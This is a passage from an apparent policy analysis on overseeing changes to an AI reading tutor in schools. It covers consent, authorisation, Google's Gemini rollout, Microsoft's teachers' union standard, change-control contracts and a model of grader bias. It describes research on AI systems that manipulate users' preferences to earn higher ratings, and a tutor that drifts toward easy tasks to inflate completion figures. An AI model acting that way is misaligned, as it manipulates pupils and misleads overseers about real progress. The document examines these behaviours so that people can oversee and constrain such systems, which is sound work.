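| Compel the vendor to release records that it withholds | Regulator, after a complaint | Regulator | Vendor | State education department, if the law gives it the power |

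Classroom teachers hold none of these duties because they cannot see the rules the system follows. They still use their judgement about individual pupils and tell the principal when something looks wrong. The vendor and the school share the duty of repair, since the vendor can correct a pupil's record in an afternoon but only the school can make up for the reading the pupil missed.

With these duties in place, the product manager would have learned before February that the old model was about to be withdrawn. The head of engineering would have tested the new model on answers the old one had already marked, and might have noticed that it gave informal answers lower marks. If that test had missed the problem, the director of assessment might still have found it in the spring, when completions rose but reading scores did not. That check is slower because a district that tests reading three times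 a year can take months to see a change. If the vendor had refused to release its marking logs, the superintendent would have had to rely on the contract, since the state education department could not yet have ordered their release.

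## Getting permission for a change of purpose

The vendor of the reading tutor must now announce a change before making it. Someone must then accept or refuse it on behalf of 20,000 pupils, and the school board, parents, teachers and pupils all have some claim to that decision.

### Why consent is weak in a classroom

In medicine, where the rules of consent are most developed, a patient's agreement counts only if the patient has the relevant information, understands it, is free to refuse and agrees to something specific. For example, a patient who agrees to surgery on one knee has not agreed to surgery on the other.

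A reading tutor makes all four conditions hard to meet. Parents have little information because they usually hear about a change from the school, which may not know about it. Understanding is hard because pupils are minors. A nine-year-old can understand that a computer picks the next story, but probably not that it favours the kind of story children tend to finish. Freedom to refuse is limited because attendance is compulsory and the tutor is part of the lesson. A child whose parents refuse may have to do a worksheet while the rest of the class reads.

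Consent must be given to something specific, and this requirement is the hardest to meet because no explanation can make an unknown future objective specific. In September, nobody can agree to an objective that the vendor will adopt in February, or to one that the tutor will drift towards without anyone choosing it. A parent who is asked to accept "future improvements" has nothing to judge. The nearest substitute is agreement to a declared range, such as 30% to 60% easy tasks. A parent can understand that range and object to it, but it covers only the changes that somebody anticipated.

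### Four permissions that schools confuse

When a school says it has consent, it may mean that a parent consented to data collection, that the school consented on parents' behalf, that a public body authorised a purpose, or that a pupil assented.

A parent's consent to data collection covers the data, service and uses named in the consent form. Google requires schools to obtain this consent before pupils under 18 use its "Additional Services", such as YouTube and Google Maps. According to CSU Chico's *Google Workspace Additional Services Requiring Parental Consent*, schools have had to review and reconfirm these consents every year since September 2024. In a template letter, Google also tells schools to notify parents again, and get consent where required, if they add services later. A change of objective goes beyond the original consent only if it requires new data or uses the data in a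 way the form did not describe. The old form would probably still cover a switch to rewarding time on task, because the tutor already records that time.

A school can give much the same permission on parents' behalf with one signature. Under Google's terms, a school consents to "Core Services", such as Gmail and Classroom, by signing up for and using them, although Google suggests asking parents as well. The Federal Trade Commission's guidance allows something similar. The school's permission no longer applies when the vendor uses the data for its own purposes rather than for education, but this is hard to prove while the tutor is still setting reading exercises.

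Authorisation is a public body's decision that a system may serve a particular purpose, such as reading practice for certain year groups. Unlike the other three, it deals directly with what the system is for. Education Week reports that in September 2026 New York City and Los Angeles suspended student use of AI for a year, New York in elementary and middle schools and Los Angeles through high school. These were authorisation decisions, and they applied regardless of what parents had signed. An authorisation ends when the stated objective changes, when the vendor replaces the proxy the board relied on, or when the tutor's effective objective drifts from the stated one. No document changes when the objective drifts, so an authorisation can lapse without anybody noticing.

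A pupil's assent is the agreement of someone too young to give legal consent. It can cover what the pupil experiences, such as working with the tutor or having it keep notes on past sessions. Assent depends on what adults have told the pupil. If a teacher said the tutor picks stories "a bit hard for you", and it now picks easy ones, the pupil has not agreed to what it does now.

None of these permissions replaces another. In New York State, for example, a district must sign a data protection agreement with the vendor even if a parent has consented.

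### Gemini in Google Classroom

Google Classroom is a platform where teachers post assignments and students hand them in. Until August 2026, Google offered its Gemini chatbot inside Classroom only to students aged 18 or over. On 4 August, Google (2026) announced that a Gemini tab would open to students of all ages from 10 August. The tab would be on by default wherever administrators had already given students access to the Gemini app or Gemini Notebook, a study tool. It would stay off where a school had turned off Gemini in Classroom for students.

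Google made this decision on the basis of school administrators' earlier approval of the separate Gemini app. But those administrators had not necessarily considered a chatbot inside the homework platform, with prompts that draw on the teacher's instructions for an assignment. A district could have blocked the tab by switching off Gemini in Classroom beforehand, but that feature had been available only to students 18 and over, so a district with few of them had little reason to change the setting.

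Google told administrators about the plan, and whether families heard depended largely on the school. *Schools Caught Flat-Footed After Google Makes Gemini Chatbot Available to All Students* (Jiang, 2026) reports that Google said it had announced the plan in a June blog post, which gave schools time to prepare. But the principal of a high school in Plymouth, Ohio, learned of it from a news story. In *Google brings Gemini AI to students of all ages through Classroom*, a New York Times article reprinted by The Indian Express, the chief technology officer of the Palo Alto district in California said, "We seem to be the last to know." Reporters chose these few people to quote, so their accounts do not show how many districts missed the notice.

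Whoever ran the school's Google accounts had the power to refuse. Google's *Manage access to Gemini in Classroom* explains that an administrator with the right privilege can switch the feature off for everyone or for a group, which takes up to 24 hours. Pupils could ignore the tab, but parents could not turn it off. Google's terms probably did not require anyone to ask parents either. Google's *NotebookLM and the Gemini app are now Core Services* (2025) had moved the Gemini app into the category for which a school consents on parents' behalf. The app was then still off by default for new primary and secondary customers. Sixteen months later Google opened the chatbot to younger pupils inside Classroom. Neither step required a new decision from families.

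The administrator's approval also covered more than study help. Torney, in *What to know about Google turning on Gemini for schools*, points out that once Gemini is on, administrators cannot prevent students from using it to discuss personal or emotional matters. Torney writes as a critic, since his institute had already rated the product a high risk for children, but any school board may approve a chatbot for flashcards and then find that it cannot limit students to that use. Microsoft's Copilot, by contrast, is off by default for school pupils, according to Jiang, and an administrator can turn it on only for those aged 13 or over.

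On 3 November Google agreed to change the default, so that its AI tools will be off for school pupils until an administrator turns them on. Schools that refuse all AI will also lose Google Search. Goldstein and Singer's *Google will turn off search for schools in US that reject AI* dates the change to early 2027 in the United States. Gulf News' *Google turns off AI for schoolchildren by default* quotes the company's claim that schools now have "more choice, not less". In Chalkbeat's *Facing a backlash to AI in schools, Google promises changes* (2026), Eisha Buch of the advocacy group Common Sense Media calls it a "choice that isn't really a choice". Google is right that an administrator's silence will no longer count as agreement, but schools will give up more by refusing. New York City's schools had asked for a middle option, search without the AI summaries at the top of the results, which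 Google does not offer. Parents still cannot change the setting themselves, although Chalkbeat reports that the Trump administration is considering making limits on technology, or a parental opt-out, a condition of schools' internet subsidies.

### Who should have the decision

Asking parents for permission every time a system's purpose changes could lead to consent fatigue, in which many sign without reading. If a pupil uses five AI products and each changes purpose four times a year, the parents would receive 20 forms a year for that child. Some people favour asking each time because parents know the child and live with the results.

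Unanswered consent forms do more harm than carelessly signed ones. If the parents of 10% of pupils in the invented district did not reply, 2,000 children would lose the tutor because their parents missed an email, worked a night shift or received a form in a language they could not read. SCUSD's *Google Workplace for Education* describes a real district where pupils without parental consent lost several Google services, including Google Translate, from 18 August 2025. Pupils still learning English would presumably miss Translate most, and their parents may have found the form hardest to read.

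Renewed consent is also technically hard to offer because all pupils share the tutor's rule for choosing tasks. One family cannot keep the old rule unless the vendor runs two versions. Asking each parent works better for features the vendor can switch off for individual pupils, such as voice recording.

A district could instead authorise the change for everyone and let families object. Children whose parents do not reply would keep their lesson. But the district would be treating silence as agreement, as Google had done with districts. James O'Hagan, who oversees technology for a Wisconsin district, complained to the New York Times that a district should not adopt an AI platform just because nobody found "the right check box six months ago". A parent who never saw the opt-out form could make the same complaint. The right to object is also worth little if pupils who use it get a poorer lesson.

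Pupils share the tutor's rules, which is a good argument for parents and teachers deciding together. A group can also bargain when a single school cannot. In autumn 2026 Microsoft signed a legally binding agreement with the American Federation of Teachers, the second-largest US teachers' union. According to Education Week, the agreement requires outside audits and applies to every school under contract with Microsoft from 1 November. Elizabeth Laird of the Center for Democracy and Technology hoped it would take pressure off individual districts, whose success in negotiating with technology companies had often depended on how much money they had.

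The negotiators may not represent everyone affected. A union speaks for teachers rather than parents, and this one runs a training academy with $23 million in backing from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. A meeting of parents could outvote the families affected. If a marking fault harms only the 5% of pupils who write in a dialect, the other families have no complaint and could vote to accept it.

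For that reason, some protections should hold regardless of what anyone signs. The EU's ban on inferring pupils' emotions from their faces already works this way. Microsoft's agreement prohibits features "designed to foster emotional attachment or dependency" and features that keep students engaged for longer than a learning task requires, and these prohibitions could also be fixed limits. Fixed limits protect children even if their parents never open the email. But somebody has to set them, and a limit set too broadly would forbid good teaching. A chatbot clearly should not send a child reminders at bedtime, but it is much harder to say whether a tutor keeps a girl longer than the task requires when it offers her another chapter of a story she has just found she likes.

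A district can combine these approaches. Fixed limits can apply to every change, the board can decide on purposes after hearing from parents and teachers, and individual parents can decide about data that the vendor is able to collect from some pupils and not others.

### When the tutor changes what the pupil wants

The approaches so far have assumed that people's wishes exist independently of the tutor. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. In ordinary reinforcement learning, one fixed reward function, R(s, a, s′), gives the value of taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′. The paper instead uses R_θ(s, a, s′), where θ is the person's state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI system's actions can change θ, so the same person may score the same event differently in September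 and in June.

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a system can either show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob dislikes them at first and gives the first one a score of −100. Seeing it turns him into a believer, and he gives each later one +100. Over ten steps, his scores add up to 800 (−100 + 9 × 100), but by his original standards those steps are worth −1,000. A system trained to maximise the total of the scores he gives will convert Bob whenever it has more than two steps. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems rewarded for clicks have this kind of objective, because each click comes from users as they are at that moment.

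A tutor that learned from pupils' ratings would be in the same position. Suppose a girl wants to read a whole novel in September, and the tutor gives her short passages all year. By June she finds novels tedious and rates the passages highly. If the district asks whether she approves of the tutor, she will truthfully say yes. But her approval is partly a result of what the tutor did, so it cannot justify it. The tutor may have changed her parents' approval too, if they judge her progress by the completion certificates it sends home.

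Going back to her wishes in September is not a general solution, because a system built to serve a person's initial preferences can lock them in, as Carroll and colleagues show. In their example, a therapy chatbot keeps encouraging unhealthy thoughts because its user, Charlie, endorsed them at the start, although he might have come to question them. Similarly, if a boy said in September that he hated reading, a tutor built this way would never try to change his mind.

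Making the system plan over shorter periods helps only partly, because it can create other incentives to influence people. Carroll and colleagues also compare eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing preferences should count. Each either rewards some undesirable influence or is so cautious that, in many settings, the only acceptable action is to do nothing. They conclude that there may be no straightforward solution, though they note that people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of how to do it. Their argument uses small mathematical examples rather than observations of pupils, so it isn't evidence of how often tutors reshape children's wishes. Still, it gives a district good reason to ask pupils what they want before a change and to keep their answers.

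### How this differs from teaching

Teachers also change what pupils want, and parents hope they will. A teacher who teaches a class to love poetry has likewise helped to produce the approval she later receives. The mathematics cannot distinguish the two cases. Carroll and colleagues note that a different story with the same structure as Bob's example can make the influence seem desirable.

Richter (2025), in *The ethical acceptability of personalization via intelligent systems in education*, judges whether personalization is acceptable by looking at the learner's autonomy. Education involves what he calls the "pedagogical paradox": a learner has to become independent under somebody else's guidance. Behaviourism, the theory that teaching means shaping behaviour through rewards and surroundings, avoids the paradox because independence is not one of its aims. The control is hidden, and the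 learner merely feels free. Richter argues that "smart classrooms", which monitor pupils and try to raise their engagement, have inherited this defect. He also warns that a system which takes cues from a learner's language may threaten autonomy, because the learner cannot see the system's strategy.

The reading tutor has no cameras, but its strategy is just as hidden. But Richter goes too far when he claims that behaviourist methods either reduce autonomy or prevent it from developing. Drilling letter sounds is a form of conditioning, yet it gives a child the means to choose her own books.

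Whether pupils can choose better once the tutor is gone matters more. Borchers and colleagues warn that a learning platform can look successful by its engagement figures while learners become less able to plan, choose and adapt without its support. A school can check this by taking the tutor away for two weeks, letting pupils pick their own reading, and seeing what they pick and whether they finish it.

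Teachers' influence also has limits that an AI tutor's may lack. A teacher can tell a parent why she wants the class to read poems. Her pupils will have another teacher with different tastes next year, and she earns no more if they come to prefer easy poems. One AI tutor may apply the same preferences to 20,000 pupils for several years, and its vendor gains when they keep using it. These are differences of degree, since some teachers reward flattery without realising it and a vendor could publish exactly what its tutor encourages. The same standard can therefore apply to both. The school should be able to state the influence openly, and pupils should become more able to resist it.

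### A decision procedure for the reading tutor

Suppose that in January the vendor wants to reward the tutor for the stars pupils give each passage, instead of for completed exercises. The vendor plans to advertise the tutor as building a love of reading. The tutor does not yet collect these ratings. The district could handle the proposal as follows.

1. The vendor's product manager writes down the present and proposed proxy, the stated objective and any new data. If the district cannot explain the change to a parent in a few sentences, it sends the proposal back.
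2. The superintendent checks the fixed limits. The district refuses any change that hides the tutor's aim from families, or that rewards dependence on the tutor or time beyond what the task needs.
3. The superintendent lists the permissions that the change exhausts. New data calls for consent from the school or parents, a new proxy or purpose calls for authorisation by the school board, and a difference that pupils would notice calls for a new explanation and their assent. A change that exhausts none of them can go ahead.
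4. Before any pupil uses the new version, the director of assessment records what pupils say they want to read and what they choose from the library. The tutor plays no part in this.
5. A panel of parents, teachers and older pupils advises the board. It includes families from groups that a fault would hit hardest, and the board must answer their objections in writing, even if the rest of the panel disagrees.
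6. The board authorises the change for a fixed period and within a stated range, or refuses it. If the board does not answer, the tutor stays as it is.
7. Families can object. A pupil whose parents object gets a lesson of equal length with a teacher, and a pupil whose parents do not reply stays with the class. If the new data needs a parent's consent, no reply means that the tutor does not collect it from that pupil, who still keeps the lesson.
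8. The authorisation lapses at the end of the period unless the board renews it. The board looks at independent reading scores and at what pupils choose to read without the tutor, and gives no weight to the ratings they gave it.

The same procedure applies if nobody has proposed a change but the director of assessment finds that the tutor has drifted from its authorised purpose. The district then asks the vendor to restore the last authorised version while the board decides.

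The vendor's proposal is within the fixed limits, but it needs a new authorisation, consent for the ratings and a fresh explanation to pupils. A teacher on the panel objects that star ratings will favour whatever children already like. The board allows the change for one term, provided that at least 40% of tasks remain hard. In May the average rating is 4.6 stars out of five, reading scores are flat, and pupils are borrowing fewer long books than they did in January. The board lets the authorisation lapse, and the vendor has to restore the version that pupils used before.

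## Setting the permitted changes in the contract

The board's authorisation binds only the district. If the contract lets the vendor of the reading tutor improve its product as it sees fit, the vendor can change the tutor's target even after the board has voted against the change, without breaching the contract. The district therefore has to write into the contract the limits on changes and what happens if the vendor exceeds them.

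The usual tool for this is a change control plan, a document agreed in advance that lists which changes may happen freely, which need notice and tests, and which need approval. Medical device regulators have developed the idea furthest.

### The medical-device model

In the United States, the maker of a medical device normally has to submit a new application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. AI software that improves through retraining could require repeated applications. In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device, so that the maker can later make the planned changes without a new application. In guidance finalised in December 2024, the FDA recommends that a plan include a description of the modifications,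 a modification protocol and an impact assessment.

For a hypothetical program that marks suspected fractures on X-rays, the description lists each planned change precisely enough for someone to test it. "The program will accept images from two more brands of scanner" is precise enough, but "the program will become more accurate" is not. The description also states whether the software or a person will make the change, and whether every hospital will get the same version.

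The protocol describes how the maker will collect data, retrain the program, evaluate it and release the update. The maker might gather 3,000 new images, keep 600 of them out of the training, and promise to release the update only if the retrained program finds at least 92% of the fractures in those 600. The maker commits to this figure before seeing any results. If the retrained program finds 90%, the hospitals keep the old version.

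The impact assessment compares the device with and without each change, weighs the benefits against the risks, and considers the changes in combination. A program that learns to read new scanners may get worse at reading old ones, so the protocol has to test both. A plan can only cover changes that keep the device's intended use, so the maker would have to apply again if it wanted the program to look for tumours.

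The EU's exception for changes that a provider determines in advance rests on a similar idea. All three parts of the FDA's plan would suit a school contract, but American schools have no equivalent of the FDA, which reviews the plan before the device is sold, can reject it and can act against a maker that ignores it. A vendor left to write its own plan would have an incentive to choose wide limits and easy tests, so the district has to set the limits and pass marks itself and attach a penalty for ignoring them.

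Reading gains are also harder to check than fractures, because they take months to appear, whereas specialists can usually agree within days whether a bone is broken. A tutor's plan therefore needs quick checks on marking and on the mix of tasks, and a slower check on reading that can reverse a change even after it has passed the quick ones. The reading tutor relearns its task rule every night, so nobody could test each version before use. For that rule, the plan has to limit what the tutor does.

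### What Microsoft agreed to

American districts can borrow ready-made clauses from one source, the National Academy for AI Instruction's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026). Microsoft signed it with the academy on 7 September 2026. The academy is the training centre of the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), and the union's president signed for it. Any US district can ask Microsoft to write the protections in the standard's ten principles into its contract. The reading tutor's vendor has not signed the standard, but the district can copy the parts that work.

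The standard defines training as any use of data to alter an AI model's "weights, parameters, or behaviors". The word "behaviors" makes this unusually broad, because a vendor can change a model's behaviour without changing its weights, for instance by rewriting its instructions after studying what pupils typed. With a narrow exception for safety and security, Principle 1 forbids the provider from using data from pupils, teachers or schools to train or otherwise improve any AI model, even if names are removed. The reading tutor learns its task rule from pupils' completed exercises, so if that rule counts as an AI model, Principle 1 would ban the process that led the tutor towards easy passages.

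The vendor could still defend nightly learning under the standard, which lets a provider improve its products using "telemetry", meaning operating data that no longer identifies anyone. The provider may not use telemetry to train generative models or personalise output for individual pupils, but a rule that picks existing passages does not generate text, and the vendor could argue that the rule only learns which passages work in general. A district that wants to limit nightly learning should therefore name it in the contract. Removing names also may not fully protect pupils. *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI* (Sparks, 2026) cites research showing that AI models can often re-identify people from background facts and writing style, though nobody has tested this on student data.

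Principle 1 could also hinder oversight. It forbids the vendor to "benchmark" a model with pupils' data, yet one of the best ways to test a new grader is to run it on answers that the old one has already marked. A vendor could cite the ban to justify skipping this test. The district can avoid the problem by permitting such tests in writing, on condition that the vendor deletes its copies of the answers afterwards. Alternatively, it can ask teachers to write new answers for the tests.

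Principle 3 gives families some control over a product's memory. A pupil, or the parent of a younger pupil acting through the school, can see the stored data, erase it, and switch memory off without losing access to the product. The tutor's notes and its running estimate of the pupil's ability would both count as memory. A family could erase an estimate that a harsh grader had lowered, but the same grader would mark the next answer and could lower the new estimate too. A pupil with memory off would start every session at the same default level, so the tutor could adapt only within that session.

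Principle 4 requires regular fairness testing but sets no timetable or pass mark. Principle 8 bars providers from deploying a tool that works materially worse for students of colour, students with disabilities or students learning English, but allows it if the provider discloses the limitation and presents a plan to fix it. Neither principle requires each new version to be tested.

Principle 8 also obliges the provider to pay for an independent, peer-reviewed study of equity and accessibility within 12 months. The provider has no say in who carries it out or what they publish, which is a strength. But it is a single study, and the researchers may finish it after the provider has replaced the model they examined. Only the academy and the union can enforce this promise.

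A district that has added the protections to its contract can end the contract over a serious breach that the provider does not fix, and can seek damages under Principle 5. The academy has a longer process, in which it must allow a "reasonable" time for repairs and may not expel a provider that is still working on them. Mother Jones' *A teachers union and Microsoft just made an AI safety deal* (2026) reports that when a journalist twice asked Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, what would happen if the company failed to comply, he referred to the remedies in each district's existing contract and said these "can vary". A district with weak remedies in its main contract will therefore also have weak remedies for breaches of the added protections.

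### Whether educators decide how a product changes

Principle 9 opens by claiming that educators, "not vendors", decide how these products evolve in classrooms, but its rule is more modest. A provider may not activate new features that involve new data, new autonomous actions or material changes to how the AI operates "without notice and ability to manage settings". The district's administrators can then turn such a feature on or off.

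This falls short of prior approval because the provider still chooses what to change and when. The rule does not require new features to start switched off, nor does it set a minimum notice period. The academy's checklist at the back mentions "required 30-day notices", but none of the ten principles requires them. The provider may give notice by email, in an administrators' portal or on a website. Microsoft already announces changes to its licensing terms on a web page, where an entry for 15 November 2026 includes a clarification about the responsible use of its AI services. Small districts probably do not employ anyone to watch such a page, though large ones may.

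The rule applies to new features, but many of the most important changes are not features. If the standard had covered the reading tutor in the troubled year, administrators would have seen the same buttons after the vendor switched to the harsher model. Even if the vendor had treated the switch as a material change and posted a notice, the only setting might have turned off the whole tutor. The standard has no rollback clause, so the district could not have insisted on the old model.

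The standard requires prior approval for some other changes. Features that act for pupils outside the vendor's own systems, such as by sending a message, must stay off until an administrator enables them. Behavioural tracking, long-term profiling and biometric data collection need the district's written approval. A district can also object to a new subprocessor (another company that handles its data) and leave the contract without penalty if it is not satisfied. That might apply if the vendor moved to another model developer, though probably not if the same developer supplied a newer model. These terms cover new data and new powers well, but not a new target that uses data the vendor already has. The vendor would, however, have to complete a privacy assessment if it used that data for a new purpose.

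The standard also has two gaps in scope. It covers only products that use generative AI and are designed mainly for education, which excludes general software for search, office work or communication even when a school uses it every day. Its ban on keeping students engaged for longer than a task requires applies only to companion-style features "designed" to do so, so it would not cover a tutor that was designed to teach but learned to drag out its exercises.

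### Who has been bound since November

Accounts differ on whether a district must act to get these protections. In *Microsoft's move in the AI school debate*, Gioino (2026) reports Smith saying they would take effect on 1 November for every district that works with Microsoft, even if the district did nothing. Sparks likewise wrote that the standards would apply to existing contracts from that date.

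The agreement itself suggests that districts must choose the protections, since its principles apply to a customer "who has opted in" and a district can enforce the protections once its own agreement includes them. Microsoft's fact sheet, *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools*, says that the company will make the protections "available" from 1 November and that districts can add them without renegotiating. K-12 Dive described the arrangement in the same way. The best evidence is Keierleber's report of 2 December, after that date, that about two dozen of the country's roughly 13,000 districts had expressed interest in adding the terms. Keierleber also reported that Justin Spelhaug, who runs Microsoft's work with schools, said districts that adopt the terms can enforce them.

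A district should therefore assume that it has no enforceable rights under the standard until its own agreement includes them. Smith's remark could still be true in a weaker sense if Microsoft follows the same practices for all its customers, but Microsoft can drop any practice it has no obligation to follow. Adding the terms is a small step for a district that already has a suitable contract, such as Northshore School District's *Standard Student Data Privacy Agreement* (2024), signed with Microsoft in Washington State. A district should add them soon, because the standard lasts only two years unless both sides renew it, and a provider can withdraw with 60 days' notice. Protections already in a district's contract remain in force if the union later expels the provider.

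Anthropic, which makes Claude, signed in November. Its agreement covers Claude for Teachers, which has no tools for students. *Anthropic enters student AI privacy agreement with teachers unions* (Modan, 2026) reports that the terms apply to the company's existing agreements with districts, and *Teachers unions, Anthropic sign binding AI safety and privacy pact for schools* (NJTODAY.NEWS, 2026) cites the union as saying they apply automatically. But Anthropic's signed copy of the National Academy for AI Instruction standard has the same opt-in wording as Microsoft's, so a district that uses Claude for Teachers should also ask for written confirmation.

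Education Week's *Anthropic Agrees to Protections for Teachers Who Use Claude* (2026) adds that districts must opt in for future licences and that the agreement would not necessarily cover products other companies build on Claude. The reading tutor runs on another company's model, so that developer's promises about its own classroom product may not cover the tutor. In November the union was still negotiating with OpenAI and had no agreement with Meta or with Google, the leading supplier of technology to American schools.

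The standard's defenders mostly present it as a start. Randi Weingarten, the AFT's president, called it "iron-clad" but also a first step, and wants the same protections in law. Michael Mulgrew, who leads the union's New York City affiliate and helped negotiate the standard, said it "starts to level the playing field" for districts. He still supported the city's ban on student use of AI, so he did not consider the standard enough reason to let pupils use these products.

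Kelly Clancy, the Brooklyn mother who campaigned for a moratorium, told Keierleber that it was "a giant nothingburger" because it did not deal with the effects of AI on learning and wellbeing. Townhall's *The Phony Altruism of Big Tech* (2026), an opinion column, argues that a product can meet a privacy standard and still undermine learning, and that Microsoft gains customers by becoming the "safe" choice. Clancy's description is too harsh on the ban on training and the approval rules for new data, which give many districts new rights. But the critics are right about learning, because a tutor could comply with all ten principles while its pupils finished more exercises and read no better.

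### A plan for the reading tutor

The invented district writes its own change control plan and attaches it to the contract. It sorts the changes in its inventory into three classes.

| Class | Changes | Condition | If the condition is not met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logged only | Updates to pupils' estimates; nightly learning of the task rule | Easy tasks stay between 30% and 60% each week across the district, and below 80% for each pupil over four weeks | Vendor restores the last rule that met the limits within two school days |
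| Notice and retest | New base model; new instructions; new difficulty labels or passage lengths | 30 days' notice, an impact assessment and a pass on the agreed tests | Pupils stay on the old version |
| Prior approval | New target or new weights in the reward; new data or a new use of old data; new power to act, such as messaging parents or writing its own instructions | Authorisation by the school board, and any consent the law requires | The change does not happen |

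The upper limit on easy tasks follows from the earlier worked example. When 60% of tasks are easy, 100 tasks teach 22.8 units, 5% less than the 24 from an even mix. If the tutor sets only easy tasks, the loss is 25%. The tutor can still learn towards its proxy, but the limit caps the loss at a level the district has accepted in advance. If the director of assessment later finds that the real figures differ, the district can change the limit.

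The plan also sets a limit for each pupil, because a district-wide average can hide large differences between pupils. If half the pupils got only easy tasks and the other half got 20% easy tasks, the average would be 60%, and nobody looking at it would notice the difference. A teacher can lift the limit for a child who needs easier work for a while, and the log records that she did.

Changes to difficulty labels belong in the middle class because the vendor could otherwise meet the limits by relabelling easy passages as hard. Changes to the reward belong in the strictest class, even if they alter only one number, because a single weight can determine whether a tutor teaches or gives answers away.

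For each change that needs a retest, the vendor writes a one-page assessment of which pupils the change might disadvantage and how it might combine with other changes. In the troubled year, the shorter passages raised completions again, which hid the effect of the harsher model. In a March assessment, the vendor would have had to explain why completions had fallen before proposing a way to raise them.

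The plan needs a few rules against evasion:

- A change that is not on the list needs prior approval.
- A change that fits two classes goes into the stricter one.
- The vendor compares each new version with the one the board authorised, as well as with the last one, so that it cannot go a long way in small steps.
- In an emergency the vendor may switch a feature off or restore an earlier version at once, but it must tell the district within a day. It may not use an emergency to add anything.

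The last rule would have allowed a repair like OpenAI's return to the earlier version of GPT-4o. OpenAI's quick rewrite of the model's instructions is harder to classify, because new instructions normally need a retest. The district could accept such a fix for ten school days while the vendor tests it.

### Records, rollback, audit and exit

The district needs to be able to tell whether the vendor has kept to the plan and to act if it has not, so the contract should contain four further clauses.

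**Version records.** The vendor keeps a dated log of every change, with the old and new values, the reason and the name of the person who approved it. For nightly learning, an automatic entry with the share of easy and hard tasks is enough. The district receives a copy each month, so it still has the record if the vendor goes out of business.

To make rollback possible, the vendor saves the task rule, instructions, labels and reward for a full school year. It currently keeps the task rule for 30 days, which was too short to restore September's rule once the reading scores arrived. The vendor also stops moving automatically to the developer's newest model and stays on a named version until the replacement passes. It cannot promise to keep a model that the developer withdraws, so if that happens before a replacement has passed, pupils work through a fixed set of passages and teachers mark their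 answers.

**Audit access.** The district or its auditor may inspect the reward, task logs and test results once a year, and whenever the tutor exceeds a limit, under a promise of confidentiality. Vendors may offer certificates instead. The standard signed by Microsoft relies heavily on certificates, but most of them concern security and privacy management, and none would show that a tutor had started choosing easy passages more often.

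**Exit.** If the vendor makes an unapproved change, the district can leave mid-year without penalty and take its records with it. The standard's wording is worth copying because it requires free export in common file formats and allows at least 30 days to do it. The district should ask for the pupils' answers and marks as well as the estimates, because the next vendor can't interpret a score of 0.4 on the old vendor's scale.

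The contract should also set the sum the vendor owes for a breach, since a district would struggle to prove how much a term of poor reading practice had harmed its pupils. The simplest arrangement is to charge the district no fee for any week in which pupils used an unapproved version. The contract should also state that the plan overrides the vendor's online terms, which the vendor can usually change on its own.

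All this costs money. A small district of 1,500 pupils, for example, might pay $12 a pupil, or $18,000 a year, for the tutor. The prices below, including $50 an hour for staff time, are assumptions that a real district would replace with quotes.

| Clause | What the district pays for | Price per year |
|---|---|---|
| Version records | One hour a month to read the log | $600 |
| Notice and retest | Two teachers each marking 200 answers, twice a year | $670 |
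| Rollback | A 10% surcharge for keeping old versions ready | $1,800 |
| Audit access | An outside auditor for five days | $6,000 |
| Exit | Half a day for a trial export | $200 |

The total is $9,270, or about half the price of the tutor. Most of the work takes the same time however many pupils there are. Without the rollback surcharge, the total would add about 3% to the bill of a district with 20,000 pupils and more than 40% to this district's bill. If ten small districts shared one auditor, each would pay $600 for the audit, and this district's total would fall to $3,870. They could also share the retests if the test answers included the dialects and home languages of all ten.

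A district of this size may not have the bargaining power to get every clause. Version records and exit should come first, because they are cheap and the other clauses depend on them. Without a log, the district cannot show that the vendor broke the plan, and if the district cannot leave, the vendor has little reason to comply. A rollback clause limited to the task rule, instructions and reward is also realistic, since these are small files. Keeping an old base model running costs much more, and a small district might reasonably give up that clause in return for longer notice. If the vendor will not log its changes at all, the district should insist on a version that stays fixed during term or buy a different product.

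## Testing for changed behaviour and growing bias

The contract keeps pupils on the old version of the reading tutor until a new one passes the agreed tests, but it also lets the tutor relearn its task rule every night, within limits, without any test. The district therefore needs quick tests that compare two versions and slower tests that detect small faults whose effects build up over months. Slow faults are harder to notice, and a mathematical model of one shows why it may not appear on a vendor's dashboard.

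### How a small marking error can hold pupils back

Suppose two girls read equally well, but one writes in a dialect and the grader wrongly fails one in 20 of her correct answers. The tutor's estimate of her reading ability falls, and she gets easier passages. She answers more of these correctly, which offsets the wrongly failed answers. Her recorded success rate returns to the tutor's target, and the difficulty stays at the lower level. The dashboard then shows the same success rate for both girls, although one is reading texts that are too easy for her. Her success on them seems to confirm the low estimate.

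This is algorithmic drift, and Kamalov and colleagues calculate when it stops a pupil from learning. Their model uses these symbols:

- θ is the pupil's true ability and β is the difficulty of the passage, both on a scale from 0 to 1.
- σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns the difference between ability and difficulty into a chance of success. If the two are equal, the chance is 0.5.
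- ε is the share of a group's correct answers that the grader wrongly fails. For all other pupils it is zero.
- p* is the success rate the tutor aims for.
- ω is the width of the learning zone. A pupil learns from a passage only if its difficulty is within ω of her ability.

The pupil answers correctly with probability σ(θ − β), but the grader passes only a share 1 − ε of her correct answers. The tutor adjusts the difficulty until the recorded success rate equals its target:

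(1 − ε) × σ(θ − β) = p*

Her true success rate is therefore p*/(1 − ε), which is higher than the target. She keeps learning as long as the passages are less than ω below her ability, which means that her true success rate must stay below σ(ω). The condition for learning is then p*/(1 − ε) < σ(ω), and solving it for ε gives the threshold:

ε* = 1 − p*/σ(ω)

With ω = 0.12, the value in the paper, and a target of 0.50, the threshold is about 5.7% (1 − 0.50/0.530, since σ(0.12) is about 0.530). At an error rate of 5%, the pupil's passages are 0.105 below her ability. This is still inside the learning zone, so she keeps learning, but from easier texts than she could manage. At 6%, the passages are 0.128 below her ability, which is outside the zone. In the model, she then learns nothing and slowly forgets, and an ability of 0.50 falls to 0.41 after 100 exercises.

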